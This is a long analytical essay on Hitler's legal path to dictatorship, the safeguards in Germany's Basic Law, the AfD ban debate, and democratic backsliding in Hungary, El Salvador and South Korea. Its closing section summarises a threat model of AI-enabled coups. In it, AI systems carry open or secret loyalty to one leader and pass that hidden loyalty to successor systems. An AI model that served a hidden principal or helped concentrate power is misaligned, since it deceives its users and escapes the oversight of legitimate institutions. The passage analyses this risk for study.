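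Historical research has mostly contradicted Radbruch's explanation. Ingo Müller's *Hitler's Justice* (1987) describes judges who, long before 1933, disliked the republic and treated right-wing offenders more leniently than its statutes strictly allowed. Bernd Rüthers showed in *Die unbegrenzte Auslegung* (1968) that courts reinterpreted old statutes to suit Nazi ideas rather than wait for Hitler's government to change the civil law, often relying on broad phrases such as "good faith". Leading Nazi lawyers also attacked positivism. In his defence of the purge, Schmitt dismissed rules that did not come from the people's "right to life" as a mere web of compulsory norms.

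A judge who took statutes literally could even find grounds to resist. In 1940 Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in Brandenburg, objected to the secret killing of disabled patients because no law permitted it. Justice minister Gürtner told him that Hitler's will was a source of law and that a judge who did not accept this could not remain in office. Kreyssig retired and was not punished further. He was a rare exception, and his Christian faith moved him at least as much as his legal training. Nationalism, antisemitism, ambition and fear explain most judges' conduct better than any theory of law does.

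The explanation also suited people who needed an excuse. Hermann Weinkauff, the first president of West Germany's highest civil court, had served on the supreme court under Hitler, and he also blamed positivism for the judges' failure. But Radbruch's claim has some merit for March 1933. The leading commentators had taught that a large enough majority could lawfully abolish democracy, so a lawyer who wanted to call the Enabling Act void because of its content had to contradict the standard textbooks.

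### What the appearance of legality did

Arnold Brecht, who had represented Braun's government in the Reichsrat, believed that most judges and officials would have defended the republic against an open coup. Once the president had appointed Hitler and the Reichstag had passed the Enabling Act, they seemed to have no choice but to obey in their official roles. Schneider agrees. He argues that a modern administration depends on legality, and that officials act on an order because it comes from the competent authority in the proper form.

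The civil servants who refused to work for the putschists in 1920 are evidence for Brecht's view, although he was defending his own profession and many officials welcomed Hitler's government for political reasons. In 1933 an official who doubted the Enabling Act would have had to declare it void on his own authority, against his minister, the president and most of the Reichstag. He would have been the one breaking the rules, and he could not have expected his colleagues to join him.

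Legality mattered to the army for a similar reason. Hitler said in 1942 that he had chosen the legal route to avoid difficulties with the armed forces. Soldiers who moved against him in 1933 would have been mutinying against a chancellor their own supreme commander had appointed, and in August 1934 Hitler became supreme commander himself.

Hitler's political allies could use legal forms to put off a decision, as the Centre Party did when it left the attendance rule for another body to judge. Legal scholars treated the limits in the Enabling Act similarly. According to Schneider, they explained these limits away one after another because they wanted to fit events into an orderly system, not as part of a conspiracy.

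Foreign governments also dealt with Hitler's cabinet as Germany's lawful government. Within four months of the Enabling Act, Britain, France and Italy had signed a pact with Germany, and the Vatican had signed a concordat. In 1957 the Constitutional Court cited the pact as evidence that other states had recognised the new order.

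## What West Germany's constitution changed, and how it has held

Many of the politicians who drafted West Germany's constitution in 1948 and 1949 had been active in the Weimar Republic. Theodor Heuss, who had voted for the Enabling Act, sat in the drafting assembly with Paul Löbe, who had protested against the new attendance rule. The drafters called their text the Basic Law because they regarded it as provisional until Germany could reunite, as German History in Documents and Images explains. It has applied to the whole country since 1990.

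Most of the legal steps of 1933 and 1934 have a counterpart in the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*:

| Step in 1933–34 | Rule in the Basic Law | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Hindenburg appoints a chancellor who has no majority | The Bundestag, the national parliament, elects the chancellor | 63 |
| Hindenburg dissolves the Reichstag at the cabinet's request | The president can dissolve the Bundestag only if it fails to elect a chancellor by a majority, or if the chancellor loses a confidence vote and asks for it | 63, 68 |
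| Police detain people indefinitely without a judge | Police must bring a detainee before a judge by the end of the next day | 104 |
| Frick sends commissioners to the states | The government needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the states' chamber, to coerce a state | 37 |
| The Reichstag lets the cabinet make law | A statute must limit what ministers may regulate, and no majority can abolish the constitution's core | 80, 79 |
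| Ministers ban the Social Democrats, then all other parties | Only the Constitutional Court can ban a party | 21 |
| The cabinet sets up special courts and has van der Lubbe executed under a retroactive law | No extraordinary courts, death penalty or retroactive punishment | 101–103 |
| Hitler takes over the presidency | The president may not belong to the government, and the Bundesrat's president stands in if the office falls vacant | 55, 57 |
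| Hitler holds a referendum on his new powers | No national referendums, except on state boundaries or a new constitution | 29, 146 |

The army's oath changed too. Soldiers now swear to serve the Federal Republic and to defend the law and freedom of the German people, and they must refuse an order that would make them commit a crime.

### Choosing and removing a chancellor

The president lost most of his political power. A convention of Bundestag members and delegates from the states elects him, so unlike Hindenburg, he cannot claim a popular mandate against parliament. He cannot rule by decree, command the army or dismiss a chancellor on his own initiative.

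Under Article 63, the president proposes a candidate for chancellor and the Bundestag votes. If that candidate fails, the deputies have fourteen days to elect someone by a majority of all members. If they elect no one, they hold a final ballot, which the candidate with the most votes wins. If the winner still lacks a majority of all members, the president has a week to appoint him or dissolve the Bundestag. Hitler might still have become chancellor under this rule. The Nazis were the largest party in the Reichstag elected in November 1932, so he could well have come first in the final ballot, and Hindenburg would again have had to choose between him and a new election.

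Under Article 67's "constructive" vote of no confidence, deputies can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, and at least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the vote. They have tried this twice. In April 1972 Rainer Barzel fell two votes short of replacing Willy Brandt, partly because East Germany's secret police had bribed at least one deputy. In October 1982 Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt.

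In 1932 Article 67 would probably have kept Papen in office, because the Nazis and Communists would never have elected a chancellor together. But it could not have given him a majority for his laws. Article 81 lets a minority chancellor pass bills with the Bundesrat's consent for up to six months, though he cannot change the constitution this way. No chancellor has used Article 81, so nobody knows how well it would work in a deadlock like that of 1932.

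### Limits on parliament itself

Article 80 lets ministers issue ordinances only under a statute that defines their content, purpose and scope. The Enabling Act set no such limits. Under Article 79, parliament can amend the constitution only by changing its text, which ended the Weimar custom of passing laws that departed from the constitution without changing its wording.

A constitutional amendment now needs two thirds of all Bundestag members and two thirds of the Bundesrat's votes, so a government cannot lower the threshold by arresting deputies. But the Bundestag requirement would not have stopped the Enabling Act, because more than two thirds of all Reichstag members voted for it.

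Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, would have forbidden the Enabling Act no matter how large the majority behind it. It bars amendments that affect human dignity, the basic principles of democracy and the rule of law, or the states' role in making law. Anschütz had argued that parliament's power to amend the constitution had no such limits, so the drafters wrote them into the text.

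The Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that violates the eternity clause, but it has never done so. In 1970 it upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that let the security services tap telephones without telling the targets and replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appointed. The majority thought the clause was meant to prevent a formally legal abolition of the whole constitutional order, not every lesser change. On this reading, the clause protects well against another Enabling Act but less well against a series of smaller amendments.

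### Emergencies, resistance and referendums

The Basic Law originally contained few emergency powers. The Bundestag added more in May 1968, by 384 votes to 100, after years of protest against them by students and trade unions who feared another Article 48.

If Germany comes under armed attack, the Bundestag can declare a state of defence by a two-thirds majority, with the Bundesrat's consent. If the Bundestag cannot meet, a committee of 48 members from both chambers takes its place, but the committee cannot amend the constitution. During a state of defence, nobody may dissolve the Bundestag or obstruct the Constitutional Court, and a law can let the police hold someone without a judge's approval for at most four days. The Bundestag can end the state of defence at any time with the Bundesrat's agreement. In an armed uprising, the government may use soldiers to support the police, but must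 withdraw them if either chamber demands it. The government may not use its emergency powers against strikes.

The same reform added Article 20(4), which gives all Germans a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, "if no other remedy is available". The right would have been of little use in 1933, when Held's ministers in Bavaria and the union leaders needed armed support more than legal permission. The condition is also hard to apply when a government dismantles democracy one step at a time and some courts stay open. Anyone who resists and loses will probably be tried by judges loyal to the winners.

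West Germany's constitution provides for almost no national referendums. Hitler's plebiscites are often given as the reason, but Otmar Jung has argued that fear of Communist agitation in the early Cold War mattered more to the drafters. A ban on referendums would have deprived Hitler of some legitimacy in August 1934, but it would not have kept him from the presidency, which he had already taken.

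### Loewenstein's case for militant democracy

Karl Loewenstein, a Munich lawyer of Jewish origin who had fled to the United States, set out the theory behind several of these rules in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937). He argued that fascism was more a technique for winning power than a set of ideas, and that it worked because democracies gave their enemies the same rights as everyone else. He blamed democrats for clinging to legal form while fascists used democratic procedure as a "Trojan horse". He wanted democracies to ban subversive parties, private armies and political uniforms, and listed European states that had done so. He was also prepared to suspend basic rights for a time.

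The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had taken the opposite view in 1932. He thought that a democracy that defended itself against the majority by force was no longer a democracy.

The main objection to militant democracy is that a government can use the same powers against legitimate opponents. The Reichstag Fire Decree supports this objection, since much of its wording came from the republic's own emergency decrees. The Weimar Republic also had powers it could use against the Nazis. Their party was illegal throughout Germany from November 1923 until early 1925. In 1930, officials in the Prussian interior ministry compiled a memorandum accusing the party of planning high treason, but the national government did not act on it.

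Defenders reply that the Basic Law takes these decisions away from the government. Under Article 21 only the Constitutional Court can ban a party, at the request of the Bundestag, the Bundesrat or the federal government, and six of the eight judges hearing the case must agree. Until the court bans it, the party may campaign and hold seats like any other. Under Article 18 the same court can declare that a person has forfeited certain rights, such as free expression, by using them to fight the democratic order. The authorities have sought such a ruling against four people, all on the far right, and failed every time.

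This reply is convincing as long as the court is independent. If a government controlled the judges, it could use Article 21 to ban its rivals with better legal cover than Frick had in 1933.

### The party-ban cases

| Party | Application | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist Reich Party | 1951 | October 1952 | Banned |
| Communist Party (KPD) | 1951 | August 1956 | Banned |
| National Democratic Party (NPD) | 2001 | March 2003 | Case dropped |
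| NPD | 2013 | January 2017 | Not banned |
| NPD, renamed Die Heimat | 2019 | January 2024 | No state funding for six years |

The Socialist Reich Party was openly a successor to the Nazi party and had won 11% in Lower Saxony in 1951. The Communists were losing support by the time they were banned, and had won 2.2% in the national election of 1953. The court held in 1956 that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future.

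West Germany's treatment of Communists partly supports the objection to militant democracy. By the usual estimate, prosecutors investigated more than 100,000 people between 1951 and 1968, and courts convicted 6,000 to 7,000. The Nazis had already imprisoned some of those convicted.

The first NPD case collapsed because the intelligence services had kept paid informers among the party's leaders, so the judges could not be sure whose statements they were reading. In 2017 the court departed from its 1956 view, finding that the NPD did want to abolish the democratic order but had no realistic chance of doing so because it was too weak. The Bundestag then amended Article 21 so that the court could cut off state funding and tax benefits for parties with such aims, even if they were harmless in practice.

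The 2017 test makes it harder to ban a party merely for its opinions, but it may also force the state to wait until a party is strong. By then, a ban would shut out far more voters, and the politicians who must apply for one may hesitate.

### Protecting the Constitutional Court

Until recently, a simple majority could change much of the Federal Constitutional Court's organisation, because it was set out in an ordinary statute. Governments in Hungary and Poland had shown how easily such a majority could weaken a court. In December 2024 the Bundestag voted by 600 to 69 to put the main rules into the Basic Law, and the Bundesrat agreed. These rules include the court's two chambers of eight judges, the single twelve-year term, the retirement age and the binding force of its decisions. The amendment also permits a law letting one house of parliament elect a judge if the other fails to do so in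 time.

The important rule that judges need a two-thirds majority to be elected is still only in the statute, so a governing majority could lower that threshold and choose judges alone. But writing the rule into the constitution would have strengthened any party with a third of the seats, because other parties could not easily have got round its veto on appointments. Two thirds is already hard to reach in practice. Since the election of February 2025, the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens together have been seven seats short of it in the Bundestag.

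### The dispute over the AfD

The Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party founded in 2013, won 20.8% in that election and became the second-largest party in the Bundestag. In September 2026 it won 43.8% in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt, according to Radio Hamburg's *Senator Grote unterstützt Prüfung von AfD-Verbotsverfahren*. The party is clearly strong enough to meet the 2017 test, and the dispute is over whether it aims, as a whole, to abolish or undermine the democratic order.

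The domestic intelligence agency classified the AfD as a confirmed extremist organisation in May 2025. On 26 February 2026 an administrative court in Cologne suspended this classification until it decides the main case. Reuters' *Verfassungsschutz darf AfD vorerst nicht als gesichert rechtsextrem einstufen* (2026) reports that the judges still strongly suspected the party of extremism. They thought that demands such as a ban on minarets violated the constitution, but were not certain enough that such aims shaped the whole party. The agency had relied entirely on public sources.

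Other decisions have gone against the AfD. A higher court in Lower Saxony rejected the state branch's appeal against a similar classification, as Rundschau Online's *Beschwerde von niedersächsischer AfD gegen Hochstufung erfolglos* reports. Five states classify their AfD branches as confirmed extremist, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Verpflichtung aus der Verfassung* (2026).

None of these rulings settles whether the Constitutional Court would ban the party, and lawyers disagree about the chances of a ban. In June 2026 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group, concluded in a legal report that the AfD is unconstitutional. In August more than a thousand lawyers called for an immediate application for a ban (n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026)). Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, thinks an application would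 be unwise and would fail (n-tv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (2026)). Defence minister Boris Pistorius wants a legal review but does not expect a ban on the whole party. The court can also limit a ban to a self-contained part of a party, such as a state branch.

By early December 2026 nobody had applied for a ban on the AfD. The federal government can decide only by consensus, as the Social Democratic justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, acknowledged in Presse Augsburg's *Hubig wirbt in Bundesregierung für AfD-Verbotsprüfung*. She wants a review of a possible ban, but Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, is sceptical. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt says the AfD should be beaten by good government rather than a ban. According to dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum*, a proposal for a joint federal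 and state working group did not reach the official agenda of the interior ministers' December meeting.

The Bundesrat looks more open. *AfD-Verbot*, a page by Campact, which campaigns for a ban, lists seven states whose premiers support a working group to review one. Those states have 31 of the 69 votes. Campact expects Berlin and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania to join them, which would bring the total to 38, three more than the 35 needed for a majority. But supporting a review does not commit a state to voting for an application, and coalition partners could prevent it from doing so.

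A ban would also take time. The Cologne court is due to hear the main case from 10 March 2027, and several Christian Democrats want to wait for its ruling. The second NPD case lasted just over three years. At that pace, an application in 2027 would lead to a decision in 2030, after the next regular federal election.

### Gaps in the state constitutions

In 2023, the online journal *Verfassungsblog* began the Thuringia Project, which studied what an authoritarian party could do within the law if it gained power in one state. Its researchers found that a state premier could cancel public broadcasting treaties without parliament's approval, and that a government could replace politically appointed senior officials, including police chiefs, without giving a reason. They also warned that a party with more than a third of the seats could block the appointment of constitutional judges, and that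 the largest party, which by custom nominates parliament's president, could try to use that right to obstruct parliament.

The AfD became the largest party in Thuringia's parliament in September 2024, with more than a third of the seats. At the first sitting, the AfD's oldest deputy, who was chairing, refused to let other deputies vote on changing the nomination rule. The state's constitutional court overruled him the next day, and parliament elected a Christian Democrat as its president. The AfD has since withheld its votes for the committees that help appoint judges and prosecutors.

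In Saxony-Anhalt the party has 39 of 83 seats, as many as the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Greens and Left together. Its candidate for premier, Ulrich Siegmund, needs 42 votes to win either of the first two ballots. If neither elects a premier and parliament then votes against a new election, the candidate with the most votes wins a third ballot, as Kirsch and Heymann explain in *Wahl des Ministerpräsidenten*. Siegmund could therefore take office without a majority if his opponents did not unite behind someone else. Parliament was due to hold the first ballot on 8 December 2026.

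The AfD already chairs the parliamentary panel that oversees the state's intelligence agency, which classifies the party's state branch as extremist. Berliner Zeitung's *Tobias Rausch führt Kontrollgremium für Verfassungsschutz* notes that the panel can inspect files but cannot order the agency to stop watching the party. An AfD interior minister would have much more influence over the agency because it takes instructions from the ministry.

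Federal politicians have prepared for this possibility. The Bundestag has passed a bill that would let the national intelligence agency restrict its cooperation with a state if important security interests were at risk. The interior ministers have also dropped their unanimity rule, so 13 of the 16 states can now make decisions without the others.

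## How elected leaders end democracy by legal steps, and what stops them

Hitler's takeover resembles many later ones in method, but it was faster. Over the past 25 years, democracies have typically declined under elected leaders who worked through parliaments, courts and referendums. These leaders usually take about a decade to cause a deep decline, and most keep holding elections they could lose.

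### Executive aggrandizement and autocratic legalism

Political scientists call it democratic backsliding when a state weakens or removes the institutions that sustain its democracy. In one form, which Bermeo (2016) named "executive aggrandizement" in *On Democratic Backsliding*, an elected leader weakens the checks on his office one by one, usually by legal means, and each change makes it harder for the opposition to block the next. Cleary and Öztürk, in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, distinguish this from an "executive coup" such as Peruvian president Alberto Fujimori's in 1992, when he closed congress with the army's help.

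According to *On Democratic Backsliding*, executive coups, open-ended military coups and blatant election-day fraud have become rarer since the Cold War, while executive aggrandizement and subtler manipulation of elections have become more common. Both are hard to oppose because elected parliaments and other democratic institutions approve them.

Huq and Ginsberg (2018) draw a similar distinction between "reversion", a rapid collapse into authoritarian rule, and "retrogression", a slow erosion of elections, rights and the rule of law. They find that over the previous 25 years the risk of reversion fell and the risk of retrogression rose sharply. Hitler's takeover does not fit neatly into either category, because he dismantled democracy through parliamentary and cabinet laws, as in retrogression, but did so in only eighteen months.

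This legal technique is called "autocratic legalism". De Sa e Silva traces the term to the political scientist Javier Corrales and credits the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele with making it widely known. In *Autocratic Legalism*, Scheppele proposes recognising such a leader early by his concerted and sustained attack on the institutions that check him or the rules that hold him to account. Her earlier work on Hungary described a "Frankenstate", a system built from rules that each exist in some respectable democracy but together leave the government unchecked, so a critic who examines one law at a time will find little to object to.

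### How democracies now decline

The most widely used figures come from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. They find 44 countries in which democracy is declining or an autocracy is becoming harsher. These governments share many methods:

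| What has become worse | Countries, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Government censorship of the media | 32 |
| Repression of civil society organisations | 30 |
| Independence of election authorities | 25 |
| Government intimidation during elections | 21 |
| Oversight of the government by parliament | 19 |

Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those no longer are. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive. The count may overstate the danger, because it covers only declines still under way in 2025 and leaves out those that had already ended, such as South Korea's, where democracy survived. It may also understate the danger, since eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only in the last two years and may still break down.

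V-Dem also finds the present wave of democratic decline worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. This finding compares whole waves, so more countries can be in decline now than in the 1930s without any of them repeating what happened to Germany.

Expert ratings can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers disputed this, partly because a leader can weaken courts and newspapers for years before the damage shows in election results.

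### Do emergency powers cause decline?

*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The 2021 journal version of the revised study, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), puts the increase at 75%. Both figures are relative. If the chance of erosion in an ordinary year were 5%, a 59% increase would raise it to about 8%, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

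The correlation does not prove that emergencies cause the decline. A war or an economic crisis can produce both, and a leader who already wants more power may declare an emergency to get it. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this by comparing emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness but may also make the patient worse.

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt score constitutions by how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it then gains. Their *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) examines natural disasters, which governments do not choose. In disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. Basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments used the disasters as a pretext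 to extend their power.

This design partly addresses the problem of causation, because governments don't cause earthquakes. But countries choose their constitutions, and those with weak parliaments or a history of unrest may both write generous emergency clauses and have poor rescue services, which would produce the same pattern. Deaths in a disaster are also an indirect measure of harm to democracy.

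*Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney 2019) codes the formal emergency rules of every democracy from 1800 to 2012, which lets researchers compare many more cases. But formal rules only partly explain how leaders use emergency powers. Article 48 had the same wording in the late 1920s, when presidents rarely used it, and in 1932, when decrees under it had largely replaced parliamentary lawmaking.

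In *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers three ways terrorism could harm a democracy. He tentatively concludes that emergency powers matter less than the growth of a repressive state and the damage to political debate. The Reichstag fire partly supports him. The decree that followed did great harm, but Göring already had the Prussian police to enforce it.

### Hungary

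Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and two thirds of the seats in 2010. Hungary's single-chamber parliament can amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote, so Orbán, unlike Hitler, did not have to win over a party like the Centre Party. Fidesz changed the rule for nominating constitutional judges so that it no longer needed opposition consent, then enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15. It lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed about a tenth of them. It also passed a new constitution and a new election law without opposition votes.

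In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. Critics immediately compared the law to the Enabling Act, but parliament kept meeting and the government gave up this power in June. It later governed under new states of emergency, justified first by the pandemic and from 2022 by the war in Ukraine. Nord and colleagues date the end of Hungarian democracy to 2018, two years before the decree law. Orbán had done most of the damage with ordinary and constitutional laws.

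Yet Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026. The Tisza party, which the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar had built up in two years, won 53.18% of the vote, according to Xinhua's *NEO confirms Tisza's landslide victory in Hungarian elections* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026) reported that Tisza won 141 of 199 seats, against 52 for Fidesz and its ally, and that turnout was a record 79.6%. Orbán congratulated Magyar the same night, according to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026).

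Orbán's election law added votes to the winner's national total, a rule known as "winner compensation". In 2026 the rule helped the opposing party, Tisza, although the consultancy Political Capital calculated that Tisza would have reached two thirds without it, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Javier Corrales argues more generally, in the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Prof. Corrales*, that even heavily manipulated elections can remain competitive and remove leaders who erode democracy.

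Magyar then used his two-thirds majority much as Orbán had. On 13 July parliament adopted a constitutional amendment that ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, who signed it (Euronews' *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026)). The amendment also set an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which forced out the court's president, Péter Polt, and three other judges on 1 September (Vallach's *Polt skončil na poste predsedu maďarského Ústavného súdu*). Fidesz challenged the age limit, but the court said it had no power to examine it.

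Magyar's supporters can point out that Hungary had such an age limit until Fidesz abolished it in 2013, and that Fidesz had chosen the judges who left. The stated purpose was to restore the court's independence, but Fidesz calls the removals unconstitutional and nominated no successors. The parliamentary committee then put forward only Tisza's candidates, according to *Toroczkai László* (2026) from HírTv, a broadcaster long close to Fidesz. Scheppele's test would flag this amendment too, because the test looks at attacks on checks and cannot easily distinguish a leader who captures a court from one who removes captured judges. A better sign will be whether Magyar gives the opposition a real say in future appointments. He has promised a new election law and a new constitution by 2030, with a referendum on the constitution (HotNews.ro's *Peter Magyar promite o nouă Constituție și o nouă lege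 electorală*).

### El Salvador

El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, took office in 2019, and his party won two thirds of the seats in the Legislative Assembly in February 2021. On its first day, 1 May, the new assembly dismissed the attorney general and all the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. The new judges allowed Bukele to stand for immediate re-election, although the constitution forbade it. He won a second term in 2024, and in 2025 the assembly abolished presidential term limits.

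El Salvador's state of exception began in March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days. It suspended the right to a lawyer on arrest and extended detention without a court hearing from three days to fifteen. The constitution limits each suspension to thirty days, but the assembly had renewed the state of exception more than forty times by the end of 2025. By then police and soldiers had arrested over 80,000 people, in a country of about six million.

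The policy is very popular because El Salvador had one of the world's highest murder rates and now officially has one of the lowest in the region. Human rights groups report deaths in custody and many arrests of people with no links to gangs. Individual cases are hard to check because judges who owe their posts to Bukele's majority oversee the courts.

The order of events matters for judging what caused democracy to fall. Nord and colleagues find that El Salvador's democracy fell most steeply between 2019 and 2021, and they compare the speed to that of a military coup. The mass arrests came later. In both El Salvador and Hungary, the leader disabled the main checks before he obtained his longest-lasting emergency powers. Hitler did the reverse, obtaining the Reichstag Fire Decree before he controlled parliament.

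### South Korea

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of "anti-state" activity. A military order banned all political activity, including the assembly's.

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the assembly demand it. Soldiers and police surrounded the assembly building, but deputies pushed past them or climbed the fence, while staff barricaded the doors with furniture. At about one in the morning, the 190 deputies who had got in, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law. Eighteen belonged to Yoon's party. His cabinet lifted martial law before dawn.

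Special forces broke windows and entered the building, but they did not fire or drag anyone out. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to remove the deputies and that he had not passed the order on. The Constitutional Court also partly credited the protesters outside and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

The courts acted more slowly. Yoon's party defeated a first impeachment attempt by walking out, but the assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. According to *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026), the court found that the decree lacked legal grounds and broke the required procedure. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for offences that included denying ministers their right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and using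 his guards to resist arrest.

In February 2026 another court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. He has appealed and remains in custody. News' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026) gives 26 January 2027 as the date of the ruling on his appeal.

Prosecutors said Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, had proposed a cabinet meeting to make the martial law decree look lawful. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 9–3 that they had not proved this intent (KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*). The majority thought the meeting could not have restrained Yoon in any case, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*. The court upheld other findings against Han, including that he sought ministers' signatures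 afterwards, and sent the case back to a lower court.

### The dispute over Weimar comparisons

Comparisons with Weimar became common after Donald Trump's election in 2016 and returned in his second term. V-Dem now lists the United States among declining democracies, though it finds that elections there remain largely unaffected.

Critics of comparisons with Weimar object that Germany in 1933 was very unusual. It had about six million unemployed, private armies in the streets and a Reichstag in which parties hostile to democracy held more than half the seats. Daniel Bessner and Udi Greenberg, in *The Weimar Analogy* (2016), added that people have long used the comparison to justify distrust of ordinary voters. Samuel Moyn argued in *The Trouble with Comparisons* (2020) that likening Trump to fascists makes him look foreign to American history and distracts from the domestic causes of his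 rise.

The analogy is also easy to use for partisan attacks. In November 2020, politicians from the AfD, a party that opponents often compare to the Nazis, called a German pandemic law an "enabling act".

Peter Gordon, in *Why Historical Analogy Matters* (2020), replied that historians cannot understand any event without comparing it to others, and that nobody can learn from an event they have declared unique. The Holocaust historian Christopher Browning, in *The Suffocation of Democracy* (2018), compared American conservatives' cooperation with Trump to that of Hindenburg's circle with Hitler. But he expected the result to look more like Orbán's Hungary than a Nazi dictatorship, so his comparison is about the mechanism and does not predict the same outcome.

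The critics are largely right about how Hitler reached office. Depression, street violence and a deadlocked parliament explain much of his appointment, and neither Hungary nor South Korea had any of these on that scale. The critics are less persuasive about what Hitler did next, because Orbán disabled a constitutional court without a depression or a private army. Wealth has not protected every democracy either. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had fallen at an income above Argentina's in 1975, but Hungary was well above that level when V-Dem stopped classifying it as a democracy.

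### Which lessons appear in more than one country

| | Germany | Hungary | El Salvador | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's support in parliament | Narrow coalition majority from March 1933 | Two thirds for most of 2010–2026 | Two thirds from 2021 | Minority |
| Constitutional judges | Played little part | Mostly chosen by Fidesz | Dismissed in 2021 | Independent |
| Emergency rule | 1933–1945 | Most of 2020–2026 | Since March 2022 | About six hours |
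| National elections | No legal opposition from July 1933 | Unfair but competitive | Held, with the courts under Bukele's control | Free |
| Result | Dictatorship | Orbán voted out | Bukele still in office | Yoon removed |

The clearest common lesson is that a parliamentary check works only if people willing to use it have the votes. El Salvador's thirty-day limit is much stricter on paper than the Reichstag Fire Decree's "until further notice", but it has barely restrained Bukele. South Korea's right of repeal worked because the opposition had a majority and its members reached the chamber. The Reichstag had a similar right, but the German president could dissolve parliament, a power South Korea's president lacks.

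Early attacks on the press and rival institutions are also common, and takeovers of regional governments less so. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government used emergency measures and a constitutional change in 2018–2019 to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. The lesson about captured constitutional courts comes from recent cases rather than from Germany, where Hitler did not need to pack the court that had ruled on Prussia.

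The evidence for other features comes mainly from Germany. Orbán and Bukele won office in elections, so no conservative circle had to appoint them. Neither had anything like the SA, and neither banned all other parties. That last difference matters most for stopping such leaders. In Brazil, Poland, Botswana and Guatemala, according to Nord and colleagues, the recovery came when the opposition won an election, which became impossible in Germany within six months of Hitler's appointment.

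But opponents cannot count on winning. *Democracy in Trouble* pairs countries where democracy survived an elected leader's attack with similar ones where it did not, and finds that where democracy survived, the leader had made critical errors, including major policy blunders. This is plausible but hard to test, because a decision looks like a blunder once it has led to a leader's removal. Yoon's declaration of martial law was certainly a blunder, since he acted openly, in one night, against a hostile parliament, and depended on soldiers who were slow to obey.

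## Which parts of a takeover AI could do in place of people

At every step of his takeover, Hitler depended on people who could have refused him. Hindenburg had to sign decrees, the Centre Party's deputies had to vote for the Enabling Act, officials had to purge their own colleagues, and the army had to stand aside. Most of them complied, but people in similar positions have refused. Senior civil servants would not work for the leaders of the 1920 Kapp Putsch, and in 2024 a South Korean commander did not pass on an order to remove deputies from parliament.

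*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. Advanced AI here means systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 the report described such abilities as far beyond those of existing AI, so its argument is a forecast. Researchers have since tested some parts of it.

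### Three ways to need fewer people

An AI system has a singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or office ahead of the law and other institutions. The soldiers' oath of August 1934 was meant to create this loyalty in people, but it had limited success. Training might make an AI system's obedience more dependable, and every copy would share it.

Davidson and colleagues expect leaders to obtain such systems through authority they already have. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a plausible reason to demand that military AI obey him. In a war or a natural disaster, he could also use emergency powers to have AI systems installed quickly and with little oversight.

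An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users and the law but secretly works for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company would be best placed to create one. He could replace his researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to build a new generation with a secret loyalty to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty to the next, until ministries and armies were using systems that secretly served him.

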